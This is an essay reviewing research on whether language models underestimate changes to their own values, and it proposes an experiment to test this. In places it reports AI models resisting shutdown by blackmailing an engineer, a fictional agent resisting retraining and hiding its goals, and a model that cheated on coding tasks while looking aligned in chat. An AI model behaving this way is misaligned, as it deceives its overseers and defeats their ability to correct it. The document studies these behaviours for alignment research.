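| 213 fine-tuned models from the internet | Safety, often as a side effect | No | Researchers, who tested old and new versions | Usually the direction of change | The scoring rejected answers in other words |

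The objection in the last row is serious because Yoshida and colleagues gave credit only to answers that contained exactly one of five set phrases, such as "slightly riskier". A model that correctly wrote "I refuse less often now" would have been marked wrong. The untrained models' poor results are therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than they appear.

In every row where someone established a change, a researcher had kept the first answer or the first version. The human and model experiments otherwise have little in common. People forecast their values, recalled them and defended false ones, while models mostly described what they were like at the time or tried to detect an intrusion. Only the last row involves asking models how they had changed, and no row involves a model forecasting its own values. Nobody appears to have tested language models for the end-of-history illusion itself.

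### Copying how people write about themselves

Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text as its author might have. If people write a lot about how they have changed and little about how they will change, a model could reproduce that pattern without any vanity or failure of imagination.

Human writing often describes personal change, but it may not protect a model from the illusion, because most memoirs, conversion stories and apologies for youthful opinions look back. A writer who describes how foolish she was at twenty, but doesn't consider how she may change by sixty, fits the pattern the 2013 studies found. Only text that predicts change would teach a model to expect it. Some text does, including the research on the illusion, and a model that has read it might correct its forecasts or at least recite the finding.

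Models also learn from what people write about AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why a model's self-descriptions fit other models almost as well as they fit the model itself. Pre-training includes plenty of text about how AI assistants behave, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They add that a person answering a survey can't have learned her self-image from descriptions of the other respondents. That is a little too strong, since Nisbett and Wilson thought people absorb many of their theories about themselves from their culture, though a person can also draw on her own experience.

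If Blandfort and Pawar are right, a model may well get its self-image from text, but it wouldn't necessarily pick up this error. People often write that AI changes quickly, and a model that applied this to itself might predict too much change.

Comparing a model's answers across languages would be an easy test. In the research that Young describes, the gap between recalled and predicted change was larger among Americans than among Japanese people. A model that had copied this pattern from text might show a larger gap when it writes as an American in English than when it writes as a Japanese person in Japanese. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against copying, because models carry patterns from one language into another.

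### Learning from people's judgements

Developers also reward the answers that raters prefer. Raters who think good character is steady might prefer "I value honesty" to "I value honesty, though my last round of training may have changed that". Training on their choices would teach a model to deny that its values had changed, whether or not they had.

There is little evidence for this so far. Wu's raters did not object to 91% of swapped answers, so people can lose track of their own choices, but that doesn't mean they reward models for sounding stable. Models describe themselves as better behaved than AI agents in general. Raters may like this, but the models could also have learned it from text.

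One result suggests that raters are not a major source of models' opinions. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models on example answers, then trained them further on preferences between pairs of answers, using three common methods and two popular datasets. The further training hardly changed the models' stances on subjects such as abortion, so the models mostly kept what they had learned from the example answers.

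However, how a model talks about itself could change while its views on abortion stay the same. Researchers could test this by showing raters two replies to "Has training changed your values?" that differ only in that one admits the possibility and the other denies it. If raters consistently prefer the denial, training on their choices would probably make denials more common.

### Having no earlier self to consult

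Unlike Ines, who has some memory of being thirty, a fine-tuned model has no memory of its earlier version. Unless someone gives it that version's answers, it can describe them only from its current weights and the text it has processed.

A related error is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out are bad at estimating what they would have thought beforehand. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models have similar trouble. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions mentioned the person's race and gender and some didn't. They then showed the models the full version and asked how they would have decided without knowing those two facts.

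They measured the answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Zero means an even chance, and a shift of 1.34 from zero raises the chance of "yes" to about 79%. The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers were from those it gave when it really lacked the knowledge to answer.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
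| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Instructing the models to reconstruct the uninformed answer moved GPT-4.1 more than twice as far from it, and Qwen about four times as far. Part of this may be greater certainty about the same decision, but the instruction also tended to change a "no" to a "yes".

The weights stayed the same, and only the information differed. Reconstructing the answers of a version with other values is a different task and may be harder.

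Unlike people, models can be given a way to put a question to a fresh copy of themselves that hasn't seen the unwanted facts. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for this. When asked to answer as if they hadn't known those facts, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

But a fresh copy can't recover the model's old values, because it has the same fine-tuned weights. It would give the model's present opinion, which is where people start when they recall past opinions, according to Ross's account of memory. The model would need access to the version from before the fine-tuning, which only someone who had kept it could provide.

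This route has the best evidence of the three, but it isn't really inheritance. A system trained only on chess games would also have no copy of its earlier weights, and if it misjudged how much its play had changed, nobody would say it had learned the error from people.

### Why the causes may differ

Psychologists have suggested that people underestimate change because they like themselves as they are, because they find a different future self hard to imagine, and because they infer what they used to be like from what they are like now. It isn't clear that the first explanation applies to models, because a model can write flattering things about itself as a result of training that rewarded them, without having anything like self-esteem.

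Imagining change shouldn't be difficult for a model in the way it is for people, since it can describe a more ambitious version of itself as fluently as anything else. But it lacks information about how it will change, because its next round of training depends on decisions its developer may not have made yet. "About the same" may then be a reasonable answer, and the best-guess objection applies to models at least as strongly as to people.

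The tendency to rebuild the past from the present has a closer counterpart in language models. People's answers about their past also draw on real memories, but a fine-tuned model without records has none, so Ross's account of this tendency may describe models better than it describes people.

Models are also easier to correct. Blandfort and Pawar suggest letting a model look up a stored record of its own behaviour, so that it could describe itself accurately without introspection. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead describes training models to report on themselves. The training uses 37 questions, each with the beginning of an answer that the model has to finish. One question is whether it is safe to assume that recent fine-tuning left the model's response patterns completely unchanged. One opening is "The pattern I would point to is that I occasionally",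 so the model more or less has to name a pattern.

That may make real changes easier to bring out, but it could also teach a model to report changes that never happened, as Shenoy and colleagues' adapter did with the unmodified Llama. It also means a developer could make a model expect a lot of change or very little, so the end-of-history illusion might show up in an experiment on one version but not on the next.

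### An agent that notices a change but can't explain it

In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagined an AI system called Agent-0, whose long-term memory lets it keep learning for months and gradually changes how it behaves. Sometimes Agent-0 thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. At other times it finds that its attitude to something, such as democracy, has changed and is "not sure why".

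Agent-0 is better off than the fine-tuned models in the experiments because it notices that its attitude has changed. Presumably its memory lets it compare the old attitude with the new one. It doesn't know what caused the change, but people often don't know what caused theirs either.

Later in the story, developers retrain Agent-0 whenever it behaves strangely, and as it becomes more strategic it starts looking for ways to protect its new values. By the end, agents are hiding what they want. Asking them about their values would then fail even if they knew themselves perfectly, so this part of the story is about concealment, not a blind spot.

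The story illustrates Clymer and colleagues' Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an AI system that starts with the values its developers intended will generally lose them after enough modifications, even if the developers keep selecting versions that look good on a fixed set of imperfect tests. Clymer and colleagues count deliberate revisions as drift too. They compare good values to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room, a specific arrangement that random motion tends to undo.

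They also point out that this comparison has a weakness, because bad values that stay hidden from every test are a specific arrangement too, so random changes should undo them as well. The argument works only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and they say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this.

They think the hypothesis is "probably false" for current agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, wasn't trained to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. In their own small experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed little drift. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They call the results mixed and inconclusive.

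They also simulated 10,000 agents that developers repeatedly tested and weeded out. The aligned share fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. This decline was slow, but it was faster when they assumed that fewer of the original agents were naturally stable.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) offers a little evidence about deliberate revision. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, in nine runs each. Three values appeared in most runs of every model and were already in the first rewritten prompt. Later rewrites mainly added more contextual values, such as adaptability and care. This suggests that models don't readily abandon their most common stated values when they have the chance. But rewriting a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a model may not act on a value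 its prompt mentions.

### Self-descriptions that developers write

Some developers deliberately shape a model's self-image. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. The document plays a large part in training, and its contributors include several Claude models. When Claude says it values honesty, it may therefore be repeating a description that people wrote before this version existed.

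The description can still be true, and training a model on it may help make it true. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about their intended character, after pre-training but before the usual fine-tuning. Two models could then have different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

It is less certain how far such training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on very similar dilemmas improved a model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its misbehaviour on the test, even though the advice concerned their choices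 rather than the model's own. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

A model's self-description may improve before its behaviour does. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat answers look fine, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. People usually ask about a model's values in chat, so one would expect this kind of training to produce reassuring answers there.

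A model could show something very much like the human blind spot if later fine-tuning made it more willing to deceive but didn't change what it had learned to say about honesty. It would go on describing the character its developers wrote. In Ross's account, a person would also claim to be the same as ever, but she would be inferring her past views from her present ones, whereas the model would be repeating a description it learned before the change.

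### The missing experiment

Someone could test models for the illusion by combining methods that already exist:

1. Ask a model about its values and record its answers.
2. Show it a sample of the data for its next fine-tuning. Ask it to predict its own answers afterwards, and those of a typical AI model after the same training.
3. Fine-tune it and ask the original questions again.
4. Tell it that it has had this training and ask it to recall its first answers, without showing them. Ask what a typical model would have answered before the same training.
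5. Show it some of its real first answers mixed with forged ones and ask which are genuine.

The fine-tuning has to change the model's values, or there will be no change to predict. Training on example answers is a better way to do this than training on preferences, judging by Bhatia and colleagues' results. The researchers also need a model whose weights they control, because companies can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

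Researchers also need a copy of the model that nobody fine-tunes. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values after short conversations on unrelated subjects, such as chess or grammar. The subject affected the scores for all ten values, and putting an encyclopedia paragraph about jazz or reggae before each question affected every value except power. They found that such shifts were larger than those seen in people over years of development. Newer models may be steadier, but without an unchanged copy for comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of an unrelated paragraph for a change in values.

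Suppose the model is fine-tuned on advice from a career coach who puts success first. In this invented example, the model rates achievement at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 6 before training and predicts a rating of 3.4 afterwards. After training, it rates achievement at 4.6 and recalls its first rating as 4.2. The researchers also give several other models the same training, and they falsely tell the untouched copy that it has been trained too.

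| Whose change | Predicted | Actual | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model's own | +0.4 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| A typical model's, according to the same model | +1.2 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| The untouched copy's own | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The model predicted and recalled only a quarter of its own change. Its prediction for a typical model was much more accurate, so the error wasn't simply due to a lack of information about what such training does. This result would be the closest match to the human illusion, since children in one study also expected less change in themselves than in others. If the model had also predicted +0.4 for a typical model, it would only have underestimated the training's effect.

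The bottom row makes the memory result look worse. The untouched copy recalled a 0.3-point change that never happened, just because the researchers told it about the training. Only the remaining 0.1 points of the fine-tuned model's recalled change could reflect anything it had detected in itself.

A difference that small is hard to detect. Suppose the gap between the two copies' recalled changes has a standard deviation of 1 point across questions. By Kaplan's rule that a test can reliably detect a gap of 2.8 standard errors, 40 questions would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.44 points (2.8 / √40). Detecting a gap of 0.1 points would take 784 questions.

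The model should give a probability for every possible rating, because a single-number forecast would be open to the best-guess objection. Ines can live through the decade after 2015 only once, but researchers could return to the original model and fine-tune it on 50 different datasets, collecting a forecast each time. Suppose the model gave an average chance of 30% to a change of more than one point, but 30 of the 50 versions (60%) changed by that much. It would have predicted too little change, whichever direction it predicted.

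A general rule that fine-tuning makes models riskier wouldn't help the model much, because the rule would often be wrong. In Yoshida and colleagues' collection, the fine-tuned models became riskier on average in many of the 13 areas, but they became safer on average on copyright, and the variation between models was often larger than the average shift.

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a model reads a dataset and predicts how "an LLM" would behave after fine-tuning on it, even on prompts unrelated to the dataset. This gives a forecast for a typical model, and asking the same question about "you" would give the model's forecast for itself. Yoshida and colleagues asked models how they had changed, Blandfort and Pawar compared questions about the model itself with questions about AI in general, and Kaplan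 ran the same model twice to measure noise.

*Looking Inward* also tested whether Llama could predict a small change of its own, namely whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama had trained on its own behaviour, but its predictions were no better than those of GPT-4o, which had trained on the same behaviour and was right 76.5% of the time. A model's own forecast may therefore contain little that an outsider couldn't supply, even when the change is only one reply away.

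If a model did predict less change in itself than in others, researchers would still have to find out whether it learned this from people. They could train two small models from scratch on the same text, but remove from one model's copy the passages where people describe how they have changed or expect to change. If both models underestimated their own change equally, copying those passages couldn't be the main cause. If only the model trained on them underestimated its own change, that would be good evidence that it learned the bias from people.
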